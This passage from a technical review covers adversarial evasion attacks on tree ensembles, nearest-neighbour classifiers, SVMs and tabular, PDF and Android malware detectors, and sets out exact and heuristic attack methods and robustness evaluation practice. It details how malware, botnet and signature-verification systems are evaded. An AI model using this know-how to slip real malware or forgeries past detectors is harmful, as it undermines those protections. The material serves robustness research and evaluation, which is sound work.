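The first constraint ensures that a value below 0.5 is also below 0.9. The second requires at least two positive votes. The solution is $p_2=1$ with the other two at zero, giving a squared distance of 0.02, or a distance of 0.14. To minimise the number of changed features, the attacker replaces the objective with $2-p_1-p_3$. The solution is now $p_3=1$ with the others at zero, so only $x_1$ changes.

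Deeper trees also need a variable for each leaf, plus constraints that select exactly one leaf per tree and make it match the results of the tests on its path. To minimise the L∞ distance, the solver minimises one more variable, which must be at least as large as the change in every feature.

When the solver finishes, it either returns the exact distance or reports that the program has no solution, which means no evasion exists. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) calls this the strongest white-box attack on trees and notes that the attack can minimise any linear cost.

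Kantchelian and colleagues used the attack to compare seven classifiers that separate handwritten 2s from 6s. They attacked 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of the test set, yet evading them took smaller perturbations than evading any of the other classifiers, whether measured in L0, L1, L2 or L∞. Because the solver also gave exact distances for two linear classifiers and an ensemble of linear classifiers, the trees were clearly weaker than those three on this task.

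The comparison with the neural network and the RBF SVM is less certain, because those two faced only best-effort gradient attacks. The SVM appeared to be the most robust of the seven, but its $\gamma$ was 0.04, close to the 0.05 at which gradient descent could already fail in Han and Rubinstein's tests.

The exact attack can be slow. After Kantchelian and colleagues hardened the boosted trees by training them on adversarial examples, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. They also wrote a faster search that repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score the most. It visits each node at most once per step. On the stumps, this search would immediately move $x_1$ past 0.9. That changes the fewest possible features but moves the input about 3.5 times as far as necessary in L2, so an evaluator shouldn't reuse the search's results for another norm.

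### Lower bounds from overlapping leaves

An inexact attack gives an upper bound on the smallest distance needed to change the label. Chen and colleagues instead compute a lower bound, which certifies that no L∞ perturbation below that size changes the label.

A graph can represent a tree ensemble, with one node for each leaf that the attacker can reach within a budget $\varepsilon$ and an edge between two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a group of boxes with sides parallel to the axes overlaps, all of them share a common point, which is not always true of other shapes such as discs. So when a set of leaves, one per tree, are all joined to each other, some input reaches all of them. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) illustrates this with an ensemble of three trees, where each such set of three leaves gives one possible output of the ensemble.

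The input is robust at $\varepsilon$ if no such set has a total score with the wrong sign. Checking every set takes too long for large ensembles, so Chen and colleagues begin with a crude bound. They add up the scores of the attacker's best leaf in each tree, whether or not those leaves overlap. If this total still has the right sign, the input is certified at $\varepsilon$.

The crude bound can overestimate what the attacker can achieve. Suppose one tree helps the attacker only when $x_1$ is above 0.5, and another only when $x_1$ is below 0.3. No input satisfies both, but the crude total counts both. Chen and colleagues therefore merge the trees in small groups, keep only the combinations that overlap, and recompute the total. Each further round of merging tightens the bound but takes more time. A binary search over $\varepsilon$ then finds the largest budget they can certify.

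On ordinary boosted trees for nine datasets, the average lower bound was between 66% and 100% of the exact L∞ distance. Computing the bound saved the most time on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, where it took 1.3 seconds per input and the MILP took 68 minutes. Chen and colleagues also tried the standard shortcut of letting the MILP's integer variables take fractional values. This was nearly as slow as the exact attack and gave much weaker bounds, for example 0.003 on MNIST against an exact distance of 0.011.

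### Searching neighbouring leaves

The fastest good attack, from *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020), starts at a misclassified point and works back towards the original input. It represents the current point by the list of leaves the point falls into, one per tree. At each step it considers lists that differ in a single leaf, discards those that no input can produce or that restore the correct label, and moves to the one closest to the original input. It only has to consider trees whose leaf boundaries stop the current point from moving closer, because changing the leaf in any other tree wouldn't help. The search stops when none of the remaining lists gives a closer point.

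The result depends on the starting point. In the stump example, a search that starts with $x_1$ above 0.9 and $x_2$ above 0.3 can reach the best box, at distance 0.14, by changing the second stump's leaf. A search that starts with $x_1$ above 0.9 and $x_2$ below 0.3 gets stuck at 0.50, because changing the second stump's leaf loses the positive majority and changing the third's increases the distance slightly. Zhang and colleagues therefore start from 20 random misclassified points and keep the best result. They also apply random changes to escape poor solutions.

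The table compares average distances and times per image on MNIST for boosted trees with ten classes and 200 trees per class. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Method | L∞ distance | Time | L2 distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.011 | 9.4 s | 0.013 | 6.8 s |
| Exact (MILP) | 0.014 | 375 s | 0.043 | 32.5 s |
| Neighbouring leaves | 0.029 | 0.24 s | 0.072 | 0.24 s |
| Cube | 0.056 | 4.4 s | 0.310 | 6.7 s |
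| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | up to 29 s | 1.45 | up to 24 s |
| Sign-OPT | 0.195 | 3.7 s | 1.20 | 8.7 s |
| RBA-Appr | 0.983 | 4.1 s | 5.38 | 4.1 s |

Sign-OPT, like HopSkipJump, uses only the predicted label. Cube randomly moves a few features to the edge of an L∞ budget and keeps the change if the true class's lead shrinks. It isn't designed for L2. RBA-Appr searches only regions that contain training examples of another class, so on these images it had to change some pixel by almost the full range.

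Testing these trees only with HopSkipJump would have overstated the L2 distance by a factor of 34, compared with 1.7 for the neighbouring-leaf search. Across the nine datasets, the search found L∞ distances that were 1 to 2.15 times the exact values. It was more accurate on random forests, where its distances were at most 1.07 times the exact value in L2 and 1.17 times in L∞. The exact attack was also much faster on the forests, taking 4.6 seconds per MNIST image for L2, so approximation may be unnecessary for them.

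The lower bound for L2 in the table is weak. A perturbation's L2 norm is never less than its L∞ norm, so the L∞ bound of 0.011 already guarantees an L2 distance of at least 0.011, and the dedicated L2 calculation raises this only to 0.013. For L1, the bound was also 0.013, while the exact distance was 0.207. These certificates are useful for L∞ budgets but provide little information about robustness in the other two norms.

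The exact L∞ average covers only 50 images because of the running time, while the bound and the attacks cover 500. Chen and colleagues' MNIST figures have the same imbalance. Their bound and exact distance were both 0.011, but the difference in samples makes this weak evidence that the bound is tight on MNIST.

### Reducing the solver's work

Measuring robust accuracy at a single budget doesn't require the exact attack for most inputs. An input is not robust if the neighbouring-leaf search finds an adversarial perturbation within the budget, and it is robust if the lower bound exceeds the budget. Only the remaining inputs need the solver, which can check whether an adversarial perturbation exists within the budget instead of finding the smallest one. If the solver runs out of time on some inputs, the evaluator can report robust accuracy as a range, counting those inputs as not robust for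 the lower end and as robust for the upper end.

In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) save time by learning from earlier attacks on the same ensemble. They generated 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two datasets, MNIST and a collection of spam web pages. Fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. Their method therefore freezes the rarely changed features and removes every branch that the input can no longer reach, which leaves a much smaller ensemble to attack. Any adversarial example for the reduced ensemble also fools the full one. If the search of the reduced ensemble fails, a second variant goes back to the full ensemble.

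Cascioli and colleagues tried this with Kantchelian's MILP and with Veritas, which searches Chen's graph of leaves for the most damaging input within a fixed budget. The attacks ran 7.7 times faster on average and up to 35 times faster at best. The variant that falls back on the full ensemble still finds an example within the budget whenever the original attack would. But an example from the reduced ensemble may not be the closest one, because changing a frozen feature might have produced a closer example. The method is therefore better suited to measuring robust accuracy at a fixed budget than to finding minimum distances.

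Another way to save time is to attack a smaller forest first. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, used the open-source solver SCIP to find the L∞ budget at which 10% of a forest's correct predictions fail. They varied the depth from 3 to 9 and the number of trees from 5 to 125. The time for the exact check grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both. The budget hardly depended on the number of trees once there were enough, so a forest with a tenth of the trees gave a usable estimate 10 to over 1,000 times faster. On three of the four datasets they plotted, deeper trees failed at smaller budgets, so the small forest should keep the depth of the large one. The estimate is good for choosing which budgets to test, but it is not a bound for the full forest.

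### A random forest that reads gene activity

How robust a random forest appears can depend heavily on the kind of change an attacker makes, as a test of single-cell classifiers shows. These classifiers predict a cell's type from the activity of thousands of its genes. In *adverSCarial*, Fievet, Broséus and colleagues (2025) attacked five of them, including an SVM, a neural network and a random forest of 500 trees.

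One attack changes a single gene's value across a group of cells, for instance by setting it to the gene's 99th percentile or to an unrealistically high value. Trying each of the roughly 20,000 genes separately would take about 55 hours. The attack instead splits the genes into 100 bins, changes all the genes in a bin at once, and keeps halving any bin that alters the predicted cell type. Finding one vulnerable gene this way takes about 114 runs.

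No single-gene change fooled the random forest. On blood cells, absurd values produced 80 successful attacks on the SVM and about 200,000 on the neural network, summed over the cell types. Fievet and colleagues explain that raising a value further has no effect once it has passed a tree's threshold, while a neural network multiplies the value. Random forests also spread their tests over many genes, so one gene can affect only some of the trees.

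The bin search can miss effects, because changes to two genes in the same bin could cancel out. A forest is easy to check exactly, one gene at a time. With all other genes fixed, the output for a cell can change only at the forest's thresholds on that gene, so testing one value in each interval those thresholds create covers every possible change to it.

A second attack changes genes one after another. It raises or lowers each gene by a sizeable step and keeps the change if it favours the second most likely cell type. On one type of monocyte (a white blood cell), it fooled the SVM after changing 9 genes and the forest after changing 290. These numbers are upper bounds on the changes needed, because the attack keeps even changes that help only slightly. The forest resisted single-gene changes, but moderate changes to many genes could still fool it.

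### The distance to a nearest-neighbour boundary

A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier has flat regions too, but their walls can be slanted. Let $x^+$ be a training point with the correct label and $x^-$ one with another label. The altered input is at least as close to $x^-$ when

$$\|x+\delta-x^-\|_2^2\le\|x+\delta-x^+\|_2^2.$$

Expanding both sides cancels the $\|\delta\|^2$ terms and leaves

$$2\,\delta\cdot(x^--x^+)\ \ge\ \|x-x^-\|_2^2-\|x-x^+\|_2^2.$$

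This is a linear condition, and its boundary is the bisector, the plane halfway between the two training points. The formula for linear SVMs then gives the distance,

$$\frac{\|x-x^-\|_2^2-\|x-x^+\|_2^2}{2\,\|x^--x^+\|_q},$$

where $q$ is again the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation.

Crossing one bisector may not be enough to change the label. Take the input $(0,0)$, two training points of its own class at $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$, and one of another class at $(2,2)$. The bisector between $(2,2)$ and each own-class point is at distance $(8-4)/(2\cdot2)=1$ from the input. The nearest point on the bisector between $(2,2)$ and $(0,2)$ is $(1,0)$, but this is still closest to $(2,0)$, so the label doesn't change. The attacker has to cross both bisectors, which meet at $(1,1)$, at a distance of 1.41 from the input.

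The exact L2 attack on a nearest-neighbour classifier takes each training point of another class and finds the smallest perturbation that brings the input closer to that point than to any point of the correct class. Each search is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle efficiently. In *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) first compute a lower bound for each program, then skip those whose bound shows that they can't yield the smallest perturbation overall. Their method also covers classifiers with a learned distance that weights and combines the features.

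The largest bisector distance for a given wrong-class point is a lower bound on how far the input must move before that point becomes its nearest neighbour. The smallest of these bounds over all wrong-class points is a certificate, which equals 1 in the example. A simpler certificate is half the difference between the distance to the nearest wrong-class point and the distance to the nearest correct-class point. It needs only the triangle inequality, so it works for any metric, but here it is only $(2.83-2)/2\approx0.41$.

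*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) studies classifiers that compare the input with a small set of learned points instead of the whole training set. The geometry is the same as for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Voráček and Hein found that the bisector bound is often exact in practice, which one can confirm by checking that the point attaining it has the wrong label or lies on the decision boundary. They also account for the limits on pixel values, which can only raise the certified distance. The table shows which exact problems they found tractable for inputs limited to the range from 0 to 1.

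| Distance the classifier uses | L1 perturbation | L2 perturbation | L∞ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | Efficient |
| L2 | Efficient | Efficient | Efficient |
| L∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

### More than one neighbour

With $k$ neighbours and two classes, the attacker needs a majority of the $k$ nearest points to be from the wrong class. For $k=5$ that means three wrong-class points, however close the other two, correct-class points are. The exact attack has to solve a separate quadratic program for every combination of three wrong-class and two correct-class points. With 1,000 training points in each class, that is about $8\times10^{13}$ programs, compared with 1,000 for $k=1$.

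Wang and colleagues avoid this with a lower bound. Let $m=(k+1)/2$ be the number of wrong-class neighbours that the attacker needs, with $k$ odd. To bring a given wrong-class point into the majority, the attacker must cross the bisectors between it and all but $m-1$ of the correct-class points. This requires a perturbation at least as large as the $m$-th largest distance to those bisectors. Since the attacker needs $m$ such points, the total perturbation is at least the $m$-th smallest of these minimum perturbations. The number of bisectors does not depend on $k$, but it is large, at about 324 million for an MNIST digit with all 60,000 training images. Using only some of the correct-class points is faster and still gives a valid, though possibly looser, bound. The bound also holds with more than two classes.

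To get an upper bound, an attacker can use boundary walking or HopSkipJump. Bisecting towards a wrong-class training point, as for RBF SVMs, takes less computation. In the example with $k=1$, bisection finds $(1,1)$ immediately. For larger $k$, aiming at the middle of a tight cluster of wrong-class points works better, since a single one can be surrounded by points of the correct class.

An attacker can use gradients against a nearest-neighbour classifier by replacing the vote with a weighted sum in which each training point's weight fades with distance. This score has the same form as that of an RBF SVM, so it can also be flat in some regions, and its gradient can point in the wrong direction. The smoothed score's boundary differs slightly from the classifier's, so the attacker has to check every candidate against the real vote.

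## Keeping the altered input valid in tables, documents and software

SVMs and tree ensembles often classify loan applications, network traffic, PDF files and phone apps. As with handcrafted image features, an attack can find a misclassified feature vector that no real input has. The exact methods for linear SVMs already handle limits on single features, but these are only the simplest kind of validity rule.

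### Why an L2 budget fits badly

An L2 ball allows changes of the same size in every direction, which makes little sense for binary features. Flipping $k$ of them moves the input a distance of $\sqrt k$, so a radius of 0.5 allows no flips and a radius of 3 allows up to nine, in any combination. If a table stores a category as one binary column per option, changing the category takes two flips, and the intermediate points don't represent any category.

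Some features can only go up, such as the number of keywords in a PDF file. Others are linked by formulas. For example, an average must equal the total divided by the count, and lie between the minimum and the maximum. A change can also be valid but impractical. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) attacked a neural network that detects malicious web domains. In one altered row, the domain's registration age rose from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years.

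Validity rules limit the attacker's options, so the smallest valid perturbation is never smaller than the smallest unrestricted one in the same norm. Exact distances and certificates computed without the rules are therefore still correct lower bounds. They may be a poor guide to the attacker's effort, though, if the norm doesn't reflect that effort well.

### A row that must add up to one

Suppose a detector describes a web domain by the shares of its connections that carry HTML, images and other content. One domain has had ten connections (five HTML, three image and two other), so its row is $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. A linear SVM with $w=(4,2,0)$ and $b=-2$ gives it a score of 0.6, so the detector labels it malicious. The table shows four attempts to bring the score down to zero.

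| Attempt | New row | Sum | Score | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula that ignores the sum | (0.38, 0.24, 0.20) | 0.82 | 0 | 0.13 |
| The same, repaired afterwards | (0.44, 0.30, 0.26) | 1 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Formula that keeps the sum | (0.35, 0.30, 0.35) | 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Three "other" connections added | (0.38, 0.23, 0.38) | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |

The first attempt reaches the boundary, but its shares add up to 0.82, which no set of connections can produce. The second adds 0.06 to each share to restore the sum, and this undoes more than half of the attack. The third subtracts the average weight, 2, from every weight and moves against the result, $v=(2,0,-2)$. This direction leaves the sum unchanged, and the distance is

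$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|v\|_2}=\frac{0.6}{2.83}\approx 0.21.$$

Repair does work if the attack repeats both the step and the repair. Each round removes 40% of the remaining score, so the attack converges to the result in the third row.

The third row is the smallest valid L2 change, but it is a poor choice if the attacker can only add connections. Its shares require at least 20 connections (seven HTML, six image and seven other), so the attacker has to add ten. The attacker can also reach the boundary by adding as few as three connections, all of them "other", and a fourth crosses it.

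### Ways to enforce the rules

Projection moves an altered row to the nearest valid one, which is easy for upper and lower limits and for linear equations. In their 2013 PDF attack, Biggio and colleagues treated each original keyword count as a lower limit. For whole-number features, they suggest moving to the neighbouring point that best matches the gradient's direction. *CaFA* (2025) describes a system that mines rules from the data and projects altered rows so that they satisfy those rules. This saves writing the rules by hand, but a pattern that holds only by chance in the sample can exclude attacks that would work, and a missed rule lets impossible rows through.

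Penalties add the size of each violation to the attack's objective. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), give an example from credit scoring, where a loan must run for 36 or 60 months and the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total:

$$\min(|t-36|,\,|t-60|)+\max(0,\ \text{open}-\text{total}).$$

A loan record with a 40-month term and 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of $4+2=6$. This sum adds months to accounts, so the relative weight of the two violations depends on how the features are scaled. Gradient steps also rarely satisfy an equation exactly.

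Repair recalculates the features that depend on others. FENCE picks the feature with the steepest gradient and, if it belongs to a linked family, changes one representative feature and updates the rest. If the new row exceeds the budget, FENCE halves the step and tries again. Simonetto and colleagues' gradient attack, CAPGD, uses both penalties and repair. It cut one credit-scoring network's robust accuracy to 6.3%, but only to 30.4% without repair at each step. On the other three datasets, repair made almost no difference.

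The attacker can also search only over permitted changes, or discard invalid candidates during the search. Such a search needs no gradient, so it suits forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. MOEVA, a genetic algorithm, mutates and recombines a population of altered rows and keeps the best ones.

When the validity rules are linear, exact solutions are still possible for two kinds of classifier. Kantchelian's mixed-integer program for tree ensembles can include the rules directly as constraints. For a linear SVM with continuous features, the problem remains convex, so standard solvers can handle it. Evaluators can check a heuristic attack against these exact solutions, as they can with the unrestricted linear SVM.

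### Tables

Chernikova and Oprea compared repairing rows after an attack with enforcing the rules throughout it. They attacked 412 malicious domains that the network had classified correctly, changing up to 31 of its 89 features. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the network on 98% of them within an L2 distance of 20, but the rows it produced broke the rules. In one row, a single address had made 233.56 connections, yet the average per address was 59.94. When Chernikova and Oprea repaired the finished rows, only 2 of the 412 still fooled the network. FENCE, which enforces the rules at every step, succeeded on 98.3%.

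At that budget, then, requiring valid rows did not make a suitable attack less successful. At small budgets, Carlini and Wagner's attack did slightly worse than FENCE even though it could use impossible rows. It can't have been finding the smallest perturbations, so the difference between the two attacks doesn't isolate the effect of the validity rules. The version of FENCE that uses Carlini and Wagner's kind of objective reached only 79%.

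A second test used botnet traffic, which the attacker could only add to. FENCE succeeded on 99% of the malicious examples within an L2 distance of 16, and its successful attacks at distances above 10 needed at most 12 new connections. The number of new connections is more useful to a defender than the L2 distance.

Simonetto and colleagues later attacked neural networks trained on the same botnet data, which has 360 rules, and on three other datasets. They counted an invalid row as a failed attack. The table shows some of their results for an L2 budget of 0.5.

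| Data and network | Accuracy before attack | After CAPGD (gradient) | After MOEVA (search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Intensive-care survival, RLN | 77.5% | 61.8% | 67.7% |
| Botnet traffic, RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| Botnet traffic, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

On the botnet data, a search attack could fool TabNet every time, but a gradient attack alone would have made it look almost perfectly robust. Gradient attacks did better than search on the intensive-care data, so an evaluator should run both. Simonetto and colleagues combine them by trying CAPGD, a gradient attack, first and then running MOEVA, a search attack, on the rows where CAPGD fails.

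The RLN network's 94.0% accuracy under attack on botnet traffic was also misleading. A tenfold larger L2 budget left it unchanged, but ten times as many search steps reduced it to zero. TabTransformer withstood the longer search at the original budget. The validity rules may leave no successful attack against it, or the search may still be too weak to find one.

There is less evidence for trees and kernel classifiers. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compares several neural networks with XGBoost under these attacks and finds that most of the models have poor robustness. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports CaFA attacks on two kernel classifiers and a neural network. The kernel classifiers were more robust than the network on phishing and bank-marketing data but less robust on Adult, a census dataset.

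The kernel comparison covers only rows that were still valid after the attack, so each classifier's accuracy may be computed on different rows. Suppose an attack alters 100 correctly classified rows, 40 of them are still valid, and 20 of those 40 are misclassified. Robust accuracy is 50% among the valid rows but 80% if invalid rows count as failed attacks. A report should therefore give the number of rows altered, the number still valid, and the number of valid rows misclassified.

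### PDF files

In Biggio and colleagues' experiment, the attacker could only increase keyword counts, but adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVM, regardless of $C$. They used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, split them at random into training and test halves five times, and capped each count at 100. Allowing only increases can still make it harder to imitate legitimate files, because some of their counts may be lower than those in the malicious file.

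In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov tested actual files, rather than just keyword counts, against PDFrate, an online detector. PDFrate was a random forest of 1,000 trees with 202 features, and its score was the share of trees that classified the file as malicious. They knew the definitions of 135 features, of which they could set 35 freely and raise the values of another 33.

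Researchers altered 100 malicious files, 97 of which the classifier had originally given a maliciousness score of 100%. Some attacks imitated legitimate files, and others followed the gradient of a surrogate SVM. The median score fell to between 28% and 42%, depending on the attack and what the attacker knew. In five of the six attacks, at least three quarters of the files scored below 50%. An independent analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

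The files rarely matched the feature vectors generated by the attacks. One vector had a file size of −426,760 bytes, while the actual file was 26,782 bytes. The same vector had an author name with a length of zero but also 11 characters. Šrndić and Laskov changed the features they could and accepted the mismatch. Most files still ended up far enough from their original features to evade PDFrate.

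PDFrate's developers designed an attack that gave the most informative features random values typical of legitimate files. Šrndić and Laskov repeated it using ten features. It sharply reduced the accuracy of a local copy of PDFrate when they altered the feature vectors directly, but it was ineffective on real files. In those files, they could alter only five of the ten features, and each change affected other features as well.

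### Android apps

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give a general description of attacks on real objects. Let $x$ be the original object, $\phi$ the feature extractor and $T$ a sequence of permitted changes. The altered object has the features

$$\phi(T(x))=\phi(x)+\delta+\eta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change the attacker wanted and $\eta$ holds the side effects of making it. Suppose an app has a score of 3, and adding a component should lower this by 4. If the component also needs supporting code that raises the score by 1.5, the app ends up at 0.5 and the detector still catches it. Aiming well past the boundary leaves room for such side effects.

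Pierazzi and colleagues ask evaluators to state four things:

- which changes the attacker can make;
- which behaviour has to stay the same, and how to test it;
- what would make the object look suspicious to a person;
- which automatic clean-up steps the changes have to survive.

They also prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack exists in feature space under the feature-space rules. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly, which is seldom possible with software.

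Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 to test an attack that changes malicious apps only by adding code from legitimate ones. They tested it against Drebin, a linear SVM whose features record which components an app contains, and Sec-SVM, a version that spreads its weights more evenly. The attack evaded both detectors for every malicious app it managed to generate, excluding those for which the code-transplanting software failed. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but the resulting apps differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded Drebin. Counting changed features therefore overestimates how much protection Sec-SVM gave.

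An attack's measured success depends heavily on how the altered apps' behaviour is tested. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reran the original attack code on 100 apps and got four altered apps for Drebin and none for Sec-SVM. After they fixed one incompatibility, the attack produced apps that evaded both detectors every time. All of these apps installed, but none of the 50 tested further ran properly. A second fix got all 50 running, but only 32 still behaved like the originals according to the paper's table, or 38 according to its text.

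The attack also had larger side effects than predicted, changing an average of 20.7 features for Drebin instead of 5.0. Scano and colleagues' own attack, DroidBreaker, makes smaller changes with few side effects. It evaded both detectors every time, changing an average of 1.0 feature for Drebin and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. An attack in feature space changed the same number, so keeping the app working doesn't have to make evasion harder.

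They also compared DroidBreaker with AdvDroidZero, an earlier black-box attack, allowing each attack 40 queries per app. The table gives the share of apps that evaded detection, followed by the estimated share that evaded it and still worked.

| Detector and test apps | AdvDroidZero | DroidBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin, 2018 | 84% → 48% | 94% → 86% |
| Sec-SVM, 2018 | 89% → 51% | 96% → 88% |
| Drebin, 2020–2022 | 31% → 18% | 96% → 88% |
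| Sec-SVM, 2020–2022 | 33% → 19% | 95% → 87% |

The second figure in each pair is the first multiplied by the attack's average share of altered apps that still work, 56% or 92%. This assumes that altered apps are equally likely to work whether or not they evade detection. Scano and colleagues measured those shares on 50 apps per attack by running the original and altered versions on a phone and comparing their logs and calls to Android's built-in functions.

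The test can also fail apps that the attack did not break. In the white-box experiment, 4 of DroidBreaker's 50 apps failed. Two of them also failed when Scano and colleagues repackaged them unaltered, and in the other two the monitoring software could not record every call. An evaluator should therefore run the same test on repackaged but unaltered apps to see how many failures come from the attack.

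## Comparing distortion and success rates with neural networks

Researchers disagree about whether SVMs are harder to fool than neural networks. Some have measured a large advantage for kernel classifiers, while others have fooled SVMs with less distortion than it took to fool neural networks. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between tasks, and some from unfair comparisons.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

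A comparison should use the same inputs for both classifiers and measure perturbations in the same norm and units. A mistake about units can change the conclusion. In their 2019 study of signature verification, Hafemann and colleagues measured an RMSE of around 6 for some attacks and contrasted it with an RMSE of 0.004 for a neural network on ImageNet photographs. Their own pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, an RMSE of 0.004 on a 299 × 299 colour photograph amounts to changing one colour value by two levels, which could hardly fool a network every time. The figure makes sense if the photographs' values ran from 0 to 1, as in Carlini and Wagner's experiments. It then corresponds to an RMSE of about 1 on the larger scale, so the signatures needed about six times as much distortion as the photographs, rather than over a thousand times as much.

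The attacks should also be of similar strength, which may mean using different attacks. A small distance shows that a classifier is weak, but a large one may only mean that the attack failed to find a closer adversarial example. To prove that classifier B is more robust than classifier A on some input, the evaluator needs a successful attack on A at a distance at which B is certified robust. Without certificates, the best option is to run the strongest known attack on each classifier and check that longer runs and new starting points no longer shorten the distances.

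Clean accuracy matters because success rates exclude inputs that a classifier already gets wrong. Suppose classifier A is 95% accurate and an attack flips 30% of its correct predictions, while classifier B is 75% accurate and the attack flips 20% of its correct predictions. The attack has a lower success rate against B, but A's robust accuracy is still higher, at 66.5% compared with 60%.

Leaving failed attacks out of the mean distortion can also reverse a ranking. If an attack fools classifier A on all 100 images with an average RMSE of 3, but fools classifier B only on the 10 images closest to B's decision boundary with an average of 1, then B looks weaker. Using a median that treats the distortion of every failed attack as larger than that of any successful one avoids this, as does plotting the success rate against the distortion budget.

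### Attacks on signature verification

Hafemann and colleagues compared learned and handcrafted features by attacking SVM-based systems that check scanned signatures. Each enrolled person has a linear or RBF SVM, trained on five of that person's signatures and five from each of the other people. Half of the systems use features learned by SigNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN) trained on signatures. The others use a handcrafted method, completed local binary patterns (CLBP), which combines the ten rotation-invariant LBP codes with codes for the size of the grey-level differences and the brightness of the centre pixel, giving 200 features.

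Carlini and Wagner's attack can follow gradients through the SVM and the CNN, but not through CLBP, so Hafemann and colleagues attacked the CLBP systems with simulated annealing and boundary walking, each limited to 1,000 steps. They ran the same two searches on the CNN-based systems, which provides a check on how well the searches work.

Some attacks were meant to get a genuine signature rejected, and others to get a forgery accepted. A random forgery is another person's signature, while a skilled forgery imitates the target's. The attacks covered about 170 signatures of each kind that the four systems had originally classified correctly. The table shows the success rates, with the mean RMSE of the successful attacks in brackets.

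| Features and SVM | Attack | Genuine signature rejected | Random forgery accepted | Skilled forgery accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, linear | Carlini-Wagner | 100% (1.35) | 96.6% (6.07) | 99.4% (3.19) |
| CNN, linear | Annealing | 98.8% (5.69) | 0% | 2.3% (3.61) |
| CNN, linear | Boundary walking | 100% (3.27) | 0% | 3.5% (1.34) |
| CNN, RBF | Carlini-Wagner | 100% (1.40) | 94.8% (6.55) | 100% (3.62) |
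| CNN, RBF | Annealing | 98.8% (5.17) | 0% | 1.7% (3.17) |
| CNN, RBF | Boundary walking | 100% (3.02) | 0% | 1.7% (1.18) |
| CLBP, linear | Annealing | 63.2% (0.40) | 37.4% (0.39) | 38.7% (0.42) |
| CLBP, linear | Boundary walking | 80.7% (1.57) | 46.0% (1.17) | 46.2% (1.08) |
| CLBP, RBF | Annealing | 100% (0.36) | 0% | 0% |
| CLBP, RBF | Boundary walking | 100% (10⁻⁹) | 0% | 0% |

The attacks easily got genuine signatures rejected, and mostly needed less distortion against the CLBP systems. Annealing fooled the RBF SVM on CLBP every time with an average RMSE of 0.36, about a quarter of what Carlini and Wagner's attack needed against the CNN-based systems. A better attack on CLBP could only lower this average.

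The RMSE of 10⁻⁹ is unrealistic because the attacks used unrounded pixel values. A minute change could therefore break the LBP ties in the paper background, which preprocessing had set to exactly 0. On these 150 × 220 images, changing a single pixel by one grey level produces an RMSE of 0.0055, so no altered image stored in whole grey levels could be as close as 10⁻⁹. But at least some of the other low figures are realistic. Hafemann and colleagues show one altered signature, with an RMSE of 0.21, that still fooled the linear SVM on CLBP after rounding.

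Forgeries were harder to get accepted. Neither search got a forgery past the RBF SVM on CLBP, but this is poor evidence that the system is secure. The same searches succeeded on only 0 to 3.5% of forgeries against the CNN-based systems, even though Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded against those systems 95% to 100% of the time.

The 0% success rate for boundary walking probably means that the search had no image with the wrong label to start from, since that is the only way it can fail. Starting from one of the target's genuine signatures would have raised the success rate to 100%, although the distortion might have been enormous. The success rate of an attack without a distortion budget is not very informative unless the distortion is also reported.

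The table also shows how averaging distortion only over successful attacks can mislead. Against the linear SVM on CNN features, boundary walking averaged less distortion on skilled forgeries than Carlini and Wagner's attack (1.34 against 3.19), but it succeeded on only 3.5% of them, presumably those closest to the boundary.

Without any attack, the CLBP systems were much less accurate than the CNN-based systems, with equal error rates on skilled forgeries of 20% to 28%, compared with 5% to 12%. At an equal error rate of 25%, a system rejects a quarter of genuine signatures and accepts a quarter of skilled forgeries. The attacks used only signatures that all four systems classified correctly, so the inputs were the same for every system, but the success rates do not reflect the CLBP systems' lower accuracy.

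### Less knowledge, sturdier features and cleaned images

A real attacker may not have access to the trained SVM. In a second experiment, Hafemann and colleagues gave the attacker the feature extractor, signatures from other people, and a few of the target's signatures that the system had not trained on. The attacker used these to train a surrogate SVM, then attacked the surrogate. The resulting attacks on genuine signatures still worked 82% of the time against the RBF SVM on CLBP and 43% to 44% of the time against the linear SVM on CLBP. Carlini and Wagner's attack worked on 80% to 92% of genuine signatures against the CNN-based systems. Attacks on forgeries worked 22% to 29% of the time against the linear SVM on CLBP and still never worked against the RBF SVM. Carlini and Wagner's attack worked on 47% to 83% of forgeries against the CNN-based systems.

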